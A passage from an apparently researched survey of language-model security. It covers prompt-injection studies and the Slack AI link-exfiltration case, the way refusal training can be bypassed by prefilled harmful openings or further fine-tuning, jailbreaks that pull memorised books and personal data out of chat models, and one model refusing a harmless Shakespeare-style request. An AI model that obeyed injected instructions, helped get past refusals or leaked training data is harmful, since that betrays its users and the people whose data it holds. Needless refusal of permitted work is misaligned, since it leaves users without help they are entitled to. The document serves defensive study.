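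This rate is low, but the attack was weak. The same kind of injection succeeded only 12% of the time against the Llama model that StruQ tuned without any defence. The researchers could reach GPT-4o mini only through OpenAI's servers, so they could not run the gradient-based attacks that were most effective elsewhere. They also had no version of the model without the hierarchy, so they could not measure how much the hierarchy contributed.

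The competition in which people attacked 13 leading models is a harder test, but it measured whole systems, so its results don't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of other training. The attacks' low success rates show that current models usually, but not always, put the user's request above an instruction in a document.

The rule also only settles conflicts between instructions, and many injections don't conflict with anything. An injected instruction to install an extra package before running the tests can look like a step in the user's task. In the *INFUSE* tests, GPT-5 followed instructions like this while still finishing its assigned work. To resist them, a model has to infer whether the user would have wanted the extra step, which is harder than comparing two ranks.

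### Tests of tuned models in 2026

In *INFUSE*, one of the largest recent tests of tuned models, researchers at Vanderbilt University gave 19 models 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a program. The models could run one command at a time in an isolated computer environment. The researchers planted instructions in places the models might read while working, including file names, configuration files and terminal output. The 56 attack scenarios had aims such as stealing passwords, creating an administrator account or installing an unverified program.

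The average success rate of 19.6% comes from a language model that judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. By this measure, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Automatic checks of the computer's final state gave an average of 15.4%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so when an attack failed, the agent had usually carried on with its task.

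General ability was a poor predictor of security. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and its attack success rate was −0.28, where −1 would mean that higher scores always went with fewer successful attacks. Models that took more steps to finish the same kind of work were compromised more often (a correlation of about 0.5). Within a single model, however, longer runs were not compromised more often. The difference between models may therefore come from some other trait that goes with taking more steps, rather than from the extra chances to encounter the injection when an agent reads more files.

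The researchers also tested defences on cases where attacks had been especially successful. Adding security instructions to the prompt reduced the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but affected task performance differently in different models. Filters designed to catch unsafe chat messages reduced it only to about 44%. Security rules helped much less in the experiment where Codex ran malicious test scripts, but in that experiment the user had asked for the tests to be run, whereas these injected instructions added something to the user's task.

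Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested a different use, the writing of industrial documents. Five models turned source material into documents such as safety summaries, maintenance orders and customs forms. The injections told them to leave out facts, change them, reveal confidential details, break the required format or ignore the original instructions. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, but the models differed enormously:

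| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 89.7% |

The paper lists Claude 4.6 Sonnet among its models but reports results for Claude Sonnet 5, so it is unclear which version produced the 10.7%. The three open-weight models are small and old by 2026 standards. Their high rates are weak evidence about larger open models, and no evidence about whether publishing a model's parameters makes it easier to hijack.

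Comparing 19.6% with either 10.7% or 89.7% doesn't show whether document writing is safer than running commands, because the studies counted success differently. In *INFUSE*, the attacker had to change what an agent did over a series of steps. Watson and colleagues searched a single document for signs that the injection had worked, such as a phrase it had told the model to insert. The *INFUSE* average also covers 19 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, and would change with a different selection.

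In half of the document trials, the researchers put the malicious instruction at the end of the prompt itself instead of hiding it in the source document. These trials did not test indirect injection, since a model that obeys a line in the user's own prompt is following the instruction hierarchy. The instruction succeeded 73.2% of the time in the prompt and 57.0% of the time in the document. The rates for individual models combine both conditions, so they probably overstate how often an instruction hidden in a document would succeed.

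False information was the most effective payload. Claude followed instructions to falsify facts in 45% of trials and each other kind of instruction in 5% or fewer, while GPT-4o falsified facts every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles an ordinary correction. A supplier could also put the false figure in the source document without any instruction, and even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would copy it. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important facts against several sources.

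### The NCSC's argument

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that these defences can reduce prompt injection but may never eliminate it. David C, who wrote the article, objects to the comparison with SQL injection on which StruQ and early ChatML relied. A database treats commands and data differently, so a prepared statement can guarantee that the database never runs data as a command. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

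StruQ's front end is conventional software that can guarantee no reserved token appears in the data, and in that respect it works like a prepared statement. The comparison doesn't extend to the model, whose response to correctly marked data is probabilistic. No one can currently prove that the model will stay on its task for every possible text, and the search attacks succeeded without forging any reserved tokens.

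The defences are still useful. Reducing an attack's success rate from 97% to 8% stops most casual attempts and makes the rest harder. But even a 1% success rate doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a monitored system might block the attacker long before the hundredth.

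David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they should assume the confusion will sometimes happen and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

His main advice is to restrict what the system can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He endorses a rule from a public discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. For example, a program that reads email from strangers should be able to do only what a stranger may do. This rule applies least privilege, the principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs.

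He also advises developers to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, since failed attempts may reveal an attacker who is still refining an injection. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

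Limiting permissions makes an assistant less useful, and the advice leaves that tradeoff to the developer. An assistant that reads email and books travel is useful because it can act on a stranger's text using the user's accounts. Under a strict version of the rule, it could still read an airline's message or spend the user's money, but it would need the user's approval before spending money in response to the message.

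### What access adds to the harm

A demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service, shows why permissions matter. Chen and colleagues describe it in *SecAlign*. Slack AI answered questions by searching the messages available to the person asking, in both public channels and that person's private ones.

The attacker, an ordinary member of the same workspace, posted an instruction in a public channel that had no other members. Later, a colleague asked Slack AI about confidential information in a private channel. The search returned both the private message and the attacker's post. The model followed the instruction in the post and produced a link with the confidential text encoded in its URL. If the colleague clicked it, their browser sent the text to the attacker.

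The attacker never had access to the private channel, but the assistant did because it was working for a member, and the attacker used that access through the injected instruction. In a program that only summarised public messages, the same instruction could have spoiled a summary but could not have exposed private information.

Under the rule that David C endorses, Slack AI would have lost access to the private channel as soon as it processed the attacker's post. A less drastic safeguard would be for the application to hide any links to unfamiliar sites that the model writes. Neither measure requires the model to recognise the attack. Both would protect a system built on a base model just as well, because they depend on what the surrounding software permits rather than on the model's training.

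## Refusal of harmful requests in base and chat versions of the same model

Limits in the surrounding software apply whatever the model writes, and chat models are also trained to decline some requests no matter who makes them. Refusal does not come entirely from this training. Some base models already refuse about half of the harmful requests they receive, although InstructGPT, which was not trained to refuse, wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to. Tuning makes refusals much more common, but largely by changing the first few words of the response, so the refusals are easily lost.

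### How often base models refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a standard phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models did not refuse indiscriminately.

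The researchers had to format prompts for the base models as conversations. Qwen's base version worked with the ordinary chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers altered the template slightly and changed the name of the answering role from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA, they used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT" and left out Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have shown the base model how to behave.

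That precaution mattered because a base model's refusal rate depends partly on the prompt. According to a reply below the post, Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with plain labels and 100% with Vicuna's introduction. Many of the additional refusals were claims that the model could not understand or do the task. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures.

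The source of these refusals is unclear. Developers trained the Qwen and Gemma models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining text may include refusals that ChatGPT wrote. That might explain why their refusals often sounded like a chat model's. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, in short, blunt replies. ChatGPT's text can't explain those refusals, because LLaMA 1's web data is from before ChatGPT's release.

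Readers of the post suggested other causes. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and the pretraining data for Qwen2, which succeeded the Qwen model in the test, included instructions. One reader pointed out that assistants often refuse harmful orders. Another said a base model would probably predict less scrupulous behaviour from a "henchman", which would be easy to test by changing only the label from "assistant" to "henchman".

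Kissane and colleagues also looked inside the models for a signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions. When they strengthened this signal, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests, even when the signal came from the chat version. In Qwen and Gemma, refusals in both versions depended on the same signal, which suggests that tuning reinforced a mechanism from pretraining. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was mixed, and tuning may have changed that model more deeply.

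In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates for the base versions of Llama 3 8B (48%), Qwen 2.5 7B (35%) and Mistral 7B (16%). They also report that the refusals depend on less than 1% of each model's parameters. This result needs some caution because they found those parameters by optimising a selection of neurons until it produced refusals, which is itself a kind of training and may have helped to create the behaviour. Separate searches of one model found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%.

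Tuned models also vary widely in how often they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models refuse, found that compliance with harmful requests ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3 32B. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests. That model may refuse less often than some base models, although the rates come from different tests.

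### Measuring where tuning changes a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined which parts of a response safety training affects. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. The base and chat versions of a model then each received an instruction x and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer y, and predicted token k. To compare the predictions, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

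D(k) = ∑ᵥ π_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log( π_chat(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) )

The sum is over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Further into the answer, the chat model might give two possible tokens 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model 0.5 each. The divergence there is only about 0.02.

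For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the chat model's predictions differed most from the base model's at the first few tokens and were close to them after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They measured it on answers that the chat model would normally never begin. Lin and colleagues had also found the largest differences at the start of a response, but in answers that the chat model itself had written.

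A small change at the start can still prevent nearly all harmful answers in normal use, because the probability of an answer is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y_>1 | x, y₁)

If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if the second factor stays the same. The weakness appears only when something other than the model supplies the first token.

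Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse anywhere but at the start of a response. People who write example responses don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for the text that would follow one.

### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

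If refusal depends mostly on the opening words of a response, a base model given those words should behave more like a chat model. Qi and colleagues tested this on the same 330 instructions, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each output from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of base-model outputs rated 5.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
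| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without being given any opening words, the chat versions scored 0% and 2.1%. A base model can therefore come close to a chat model's score when given the first few words of a refusal, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The base model is just not likely enough to start a refusal without those words. Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable".

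An irrelevant or confused continuation would also score below 5, so a low score here doesn't mean that the base model wrote a sensible refusal. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 57.0% of its outputs received the highest harmfulness rating. The other 43% did not, so the test doesn't show that tuning changes only the opening. Jiang and colleagues had similar results when they wrote the start of the assistant's answer, though the rates differed greatly between models.

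### Teaching a model to stop partway

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on what they call safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that begins abruptly after them. They mixed these with harmless instructions x′ and the model's own earlier responses y′, so that it would keep its other abilities:

loss(θ) = α · E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

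The training used 256 harmful instructions, with α set to 0.2. Half of the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The table compares attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
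| Many different sampling settings tried | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Added text built from the model's gradients | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training lowered the model's quality only slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance improved most against attacks that resembled the training examples, which also began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The gradient-based attack worked about half as often as before, so the training helped but fell well short of stopping it.

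Later work has tried to explain why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to gradients, the values used to update the model's parameters, which are concentrated at early tokens and weaken at later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that later predictions stay close to the base model's through repeated training steps. The experiment with opening words is consistent with these explanations, because if a base model can already finish a refusal, training has little left to correct after the first few tokens.

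Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100. Across three models, training in stages raised this measure to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard direct preference optimisation. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assesses a request before committing to a decision, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment. The safety of the reply no longer depends on a fixed opening phrase, but it still depends on the decision, as the researchers confirmed by overwriting it.

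*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a chat model may detect that its answer is harmful well after it has begun writing it. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's message into the middle of a response. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the last word it had written. This fits the finding that Llama 3 lost much of its caution without its chat template.

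### How later training weakens refusals

Companies often train a chat model further on their own data, and this can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the data is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful instructions that got a response with the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers suggest that the new training may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

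Adding safety examples to the new data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. The damage also depends on the model and the data. In the 2024 experiments, training on conversation summaries raised Llama 2's rate from 1.5% to 23.4% but left Gemma's almost unchanged, at 2.0%.

Because later training changes the first tokens most, the 2024 paper proposes protecting them. For a target response y, its loss is:

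loss(θ) = −∑ₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ log( π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) / π_chat(yₜ | x, y_<t) ) )

Here π_chat is the original chat model, and βₜ sets how strongly training keeps predictions at position t close to that model's. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has already made a target token about 7.4 times as probable as it was in π_chat (a log ratio of 2), the push to raise it further falls to about 4% of its normal strength when βₜ is 2, but only to 90% when βₜ is 0.1. The model can therefore learn a new task while its opening words change little.

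With this loss, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses was 3.2% after training on conversation summaries, compared with 23.4% under ordinary training, and its score for the summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. With deliberately harmful training data, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. But the protection works only if the company offering the model also controls the training, because someone with a copy of the weights can use another loss.

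Training on security material can also make a model easier to manipulate. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained models on nearly 55,000 instructions and answers that describe attacks without including working malicious code. After this training, Mistral 7B failed 68.7% of their prompt injection tests, up from 9.1%. When trained instead on a version of the same material reworded to include warnings, legal limits and defensive uses, it failed 6.3%. The tests also include some jailbreaks, so these figures don't measure prompt injection alone.

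Keeping a model's weights private gives only partial protection. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) argues that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one. The developer still has some advantages, because it can inspect the training data and test the finished model before anyone uses it. A business that customises a chat model should repeat the refusal tests afterwards, because the developer's results no longer apply to the customised version.

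### Misuse of released base weights

A base model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, but it often answers direct requests badly, which partly hinders misuse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, found that plain harmful requests tended to get shallow answers, but that with suitable prompting the answers could be as harmful as those of chat models retrained for misuse. Poor answers to direct requests therefore protect mainly against people who don't know how to prompt a base model.

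Anyone who offers a service built on a base model has to put safeguards around the model, such as separate filters for requests and outputs and limits on who has access. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explains that a company can restrict the uses of a model it hosts, watch for misuse, cut off offenders and limit how much text users generate. It warns that harmful applications of an open model are difficult to limit without regulation. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without any filter.

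The safety results that developers publish for open models may not cover the base versions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These are the company's own measurements of the tuned model, and they don't show how its base version would respond. The tuned model's refusals could also weaken if someone trained it further.

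Some researchers now try to build refusals into the base model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. It often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, which might make the behaviour less dependent on one conversational format. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead adds regular reflections on safety during pretraining. In a test of its base models, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary version, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions with the reflections.

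A base model like this no longer learns only from unaltered human writing, so its refusals reflect a developer's choices, much like a chat model's. It can also refuse too much. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that another model, SafeLM, refused a harmless request on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate for a trip to Japan.

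## ChatGPT and the recovery of memorised training data

Developers can change how a model behaves by filtering or rewriting its pretraining text. The model may also store passages of that text word for word, such as a poem, a software licence or the phone number in someone's email signature. Researchers call a passage memorised if the model's parameters encode it closely enough to reconstruct it.

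In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT produced memorised training text about 150 times as often when they got it to stop behaving like a chat assistant. Chat models seem to reveal much less of this text than base models do, but the finding shows that this appearance was misleading for ChatGPT.

### Testing a base model for a known passage

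Nasr and colleagues distinguish discoverable from extractable memorisation. A passage is discoverable if the model reproduces the rest of it verbatim when given its opening, so the tester must already have the passage. It is extractable if an attacker without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it.

The usual test is for discoverable text. A researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the other 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, replace this yes-or-no result with the probability that the model writes the correct ending:

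p(z) = ∏ₜ₌₅₁¹⁰⁰ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here z is the whole passage, and the product covers only its second half. Running the network once over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to generate any text.

A long exact continuation usually has a tiny probability, even when each token is likely. If each of 50 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole ending would have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts with the same prompt. For a 50-token ending, that requires an average of about 87% per token. Llama 1 30B gave the 32-token ending of a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35.2%, or about one in three.

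The researchers checked that the threshold excludes lucky guesses by running the same test on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, no passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. High probabilities are therefore strong evidence that a model was trained on the text, though the text may have come from a quotation on a website rather than from the book.

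### Why the test understates what a chat model holds

The test suits a base model, which continues the passage. A chat model receives the passage as a user's message, so it starts a reply or declines the request. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it replied that the user had not provided complete information about the total, although they later showed that the model had memorised the passage.

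A chat model can therefore fail the test for a passage it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only completion models.

### Base models and ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first measured how much text an attacker without access to the training data could extract from 17 base models. They prompted each model with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia until it had generated a billion tokens, then counted the tokens that belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. They ran a similar test on two tuned OpenAI models, but generated less text because they had to pay for it. One was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text through a completion interface, and the other was gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model they call ChatGPT. The table gives some of the results.

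| Model | Type | Share of output copied from known text |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | Base | 0.031% |
| Falcon 40B | Base | 0.122% |
| GPT-Neo 6B | Base | 0.220% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.515% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Base | 0.548% |
| LLaMA 65B | Base | 0.789% |
| RedPajama 7B | Base | 1.438% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Tuned, completion interface | 0.852% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | Tuned, chat | 0.02% |

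Within a family, larger models usually copied more. LLaMA 7B's rate, for example, was 0.294%, well under half that of LLaMA 65B. Models trained longer for their size also tended to copy more.

By this measure, ChatGPT looked safer than every base model in the study. Nasr and colleagues then found a type of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but about 3% of it was copied from training data, 150 times the earlier rate. This was three times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which they call "the base model" although it is itself tuned. OpenAI had not released the true base model.

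"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports recovering more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, computer code, research abstracts and website terms. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found memorised details, such as phone numbers and addresses, in 16.9%. The paper also mentions information about "dozens of individuals", which seems low for that share, so the percentage may include business contact details.

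The researchers also estimated how much an attacker with more money could extract. One statistical method gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, but it had badly underestimated the total for GPT-Neo when given too little data. If ChatGPT kept producing new memorised text the way GPT-Neo 6B did, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte. That figure is a rough guess, because the two models differ greatly.

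### Checking the matches

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers needed another way to tell copied text from invented text. They combined four public pretraining collections into nine terabytes of text and searched it for exact matches. To set a minimum length for a match, they looked for overlaps with news articles written after the largest collections were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to set the minimum at 50.

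This method misses any training text that isn't in the four collections. The researchers therefore searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their own collection, so the automatic counts probably miss about half of the copied text. A match doesn't prove that OpenAI used that particular copy, but 50 identical tokens are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### What tuning hid

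Nasr and colleagues could now run the prefix test on text they knew ChatGPT had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest memorised passages it had produced and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly and another 4% almost exactly. On the same passages, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75% exactly.

The prefix test therefore missed more than 90% of passages that the chat model had already written out in full. Tuning made the passages harder to extract but did not remove them from the parameters, and refusal training is similarly shallow. The researchers suggest that the models retained so much memorised text because tuning is much shorter than pretraining.

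The two percentages don't measure how much memorised text tuning hides in general, because the researchers chose passages that the chat model had produced under attack, and because both models were tuned. The experiment also can't separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, which stops a user from having the model continue a string directly. Testing a matched pair of open models with and without the chat template would separate the two effects.

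The result gives developers a reason to test the base model before tuning it. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial model, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its remaining base models makes independent checks even harder.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. In their paper, they thank the company for helping to mitigate it but do not describe what changed. Blocking this type of prompt would stop the attack without removing anything the model had memorised. The attack did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried. However, Nasr, Rando and colleagues later used two attacks that undo a model's tuning to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025).

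### Whole books in open models

An average over all training text can hide how much of a single work a model has memorised. This matters in copyright lawsuits, which usually concern particular books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated how much of the book fell within window endings that the model could reproduce.

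Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Under a much stricter threshold, where the model had to write the ending of each passage at least half the time, it could still reproduce 43% of the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the model's developer, the figure was below 0.4% at the thresholds reported.

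A book's popularity seems to affect how much of it a model memorises, probably because passages from famous books appear on many websites. The training process matters too. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised about 4% and 6%.

These percentages also depend on how much text the model receives. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token openings, and nearly 80% when given 800-token openings. A low score on the usual test is therefore weak evidence that a book is absent, even for a base model.

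The window test is not a practical way to copy a book, because the tester has to supply the real text throughout. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried to generate all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The program had to supply chapter headings when the model would otherwise have stopped, but no prose beyond the opening words. The researchers describe this as an extreme case and think people who want to pirate a book have easier ways to do it, but an attacker looking for private information may have no other way to find it.

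### Whole books in commercial chat models

Commercial chat models add refusal training and filters, and outsiders can't see their token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether long passages could still be extracted. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Where a model refused, they used a jailbreak that tries many altered versions of the request. They counted only nearly verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

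| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures come from the best single run for each model, and the settings differed, so they don't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% measures how well its safeguards worked in that run, and the model may have memorised much more. The researchers tried 13 books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less.

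Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though the researchers don't link its removal to their report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, which the study did not test.

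The results extend the finding about ChatGPT to later models and much longer texts. But Cooper and colleagues tested base models and Ahmed and colleagues tested tuned ones, so neither study measures what tuning changed. Running both tests on Llama 3.1 70B and its instruction-tuned version would come closer to measuring that.

### Recovering the data used for tuning

A tuned model can also reveal the examples that developers used to tune it. These are valuable because a company may have paid people to write them, and a competitor could use them to train its own model. The base version cannot leak examples it was not trained on, although many recent base models were trained on some instruction data during midtraining.

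In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues used the chat template to recover tuning examples. Developers usually introduce the template during tuning, so a model associates its special tokens with tuning data. If the model is given only the start of a conversation, with no request, it writes a user's question and then answers it.

Barbero and colleagues generated a million such texts with OLMo 2 13B, whose developers had published their tuning data, and searched for the closest match to each among the model's 939,000 supervised examples. They estimate that matching by characters misses at least nine tenths of the training data that the model reproduces. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice mathematics question and its solution but changed the incorrect options. The two texts scored 0.699 on a measure of matching characters, below the usual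 threshold of 0.9, but 0.986 on a measure of similar meaning, which compares numerical representations of the texts.

Similarity of meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than 50 identical tokens. A model that has learned to write school mathematics questions may produce one close to a training example without having stored it. The researchers chose their similarity threshold of 0.95 by inspecting samples, and the result depends on that threshold.

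This distinction may not matter to a competitor if the recovered text is useful for training. Barbero and colleagues tuned OLMo 2 7B once on the original examples and once on about 930,000 recovered ones. The table shows scores out of 100 on some of their tests.

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many subjects | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 73.8 | 78.5 |
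| MATH, harder mathematics | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| IFE, following instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The recovered data worked about as well on most tests but much worse on instruction following. Gemini 2.5, a stronger model, had filtered and processed the data, which may account for some of the performance.

The researchers also recovered questions, some word for word, from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. This surprised them because reinforcement learning does not directly train the model to reproduce the questions. Even so, the probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before that training to 10⁻⁵ after it.

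The method requires control of the chat template, which users of commercial services normally don't have. An attacker of such a service would have to imitate the special tokens, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible.

### Leaks of the developer's prompt

Recovering memorised training data is different from leaking a system prompt, though people sometimes confuse the two. A system prompt is part of the model's current input, so leaking it only requires the model to repeat text it has just received. Deleting a secret from the prompt removes the risk for future conversations, but a secret in the training data remains encoded in the parameters.

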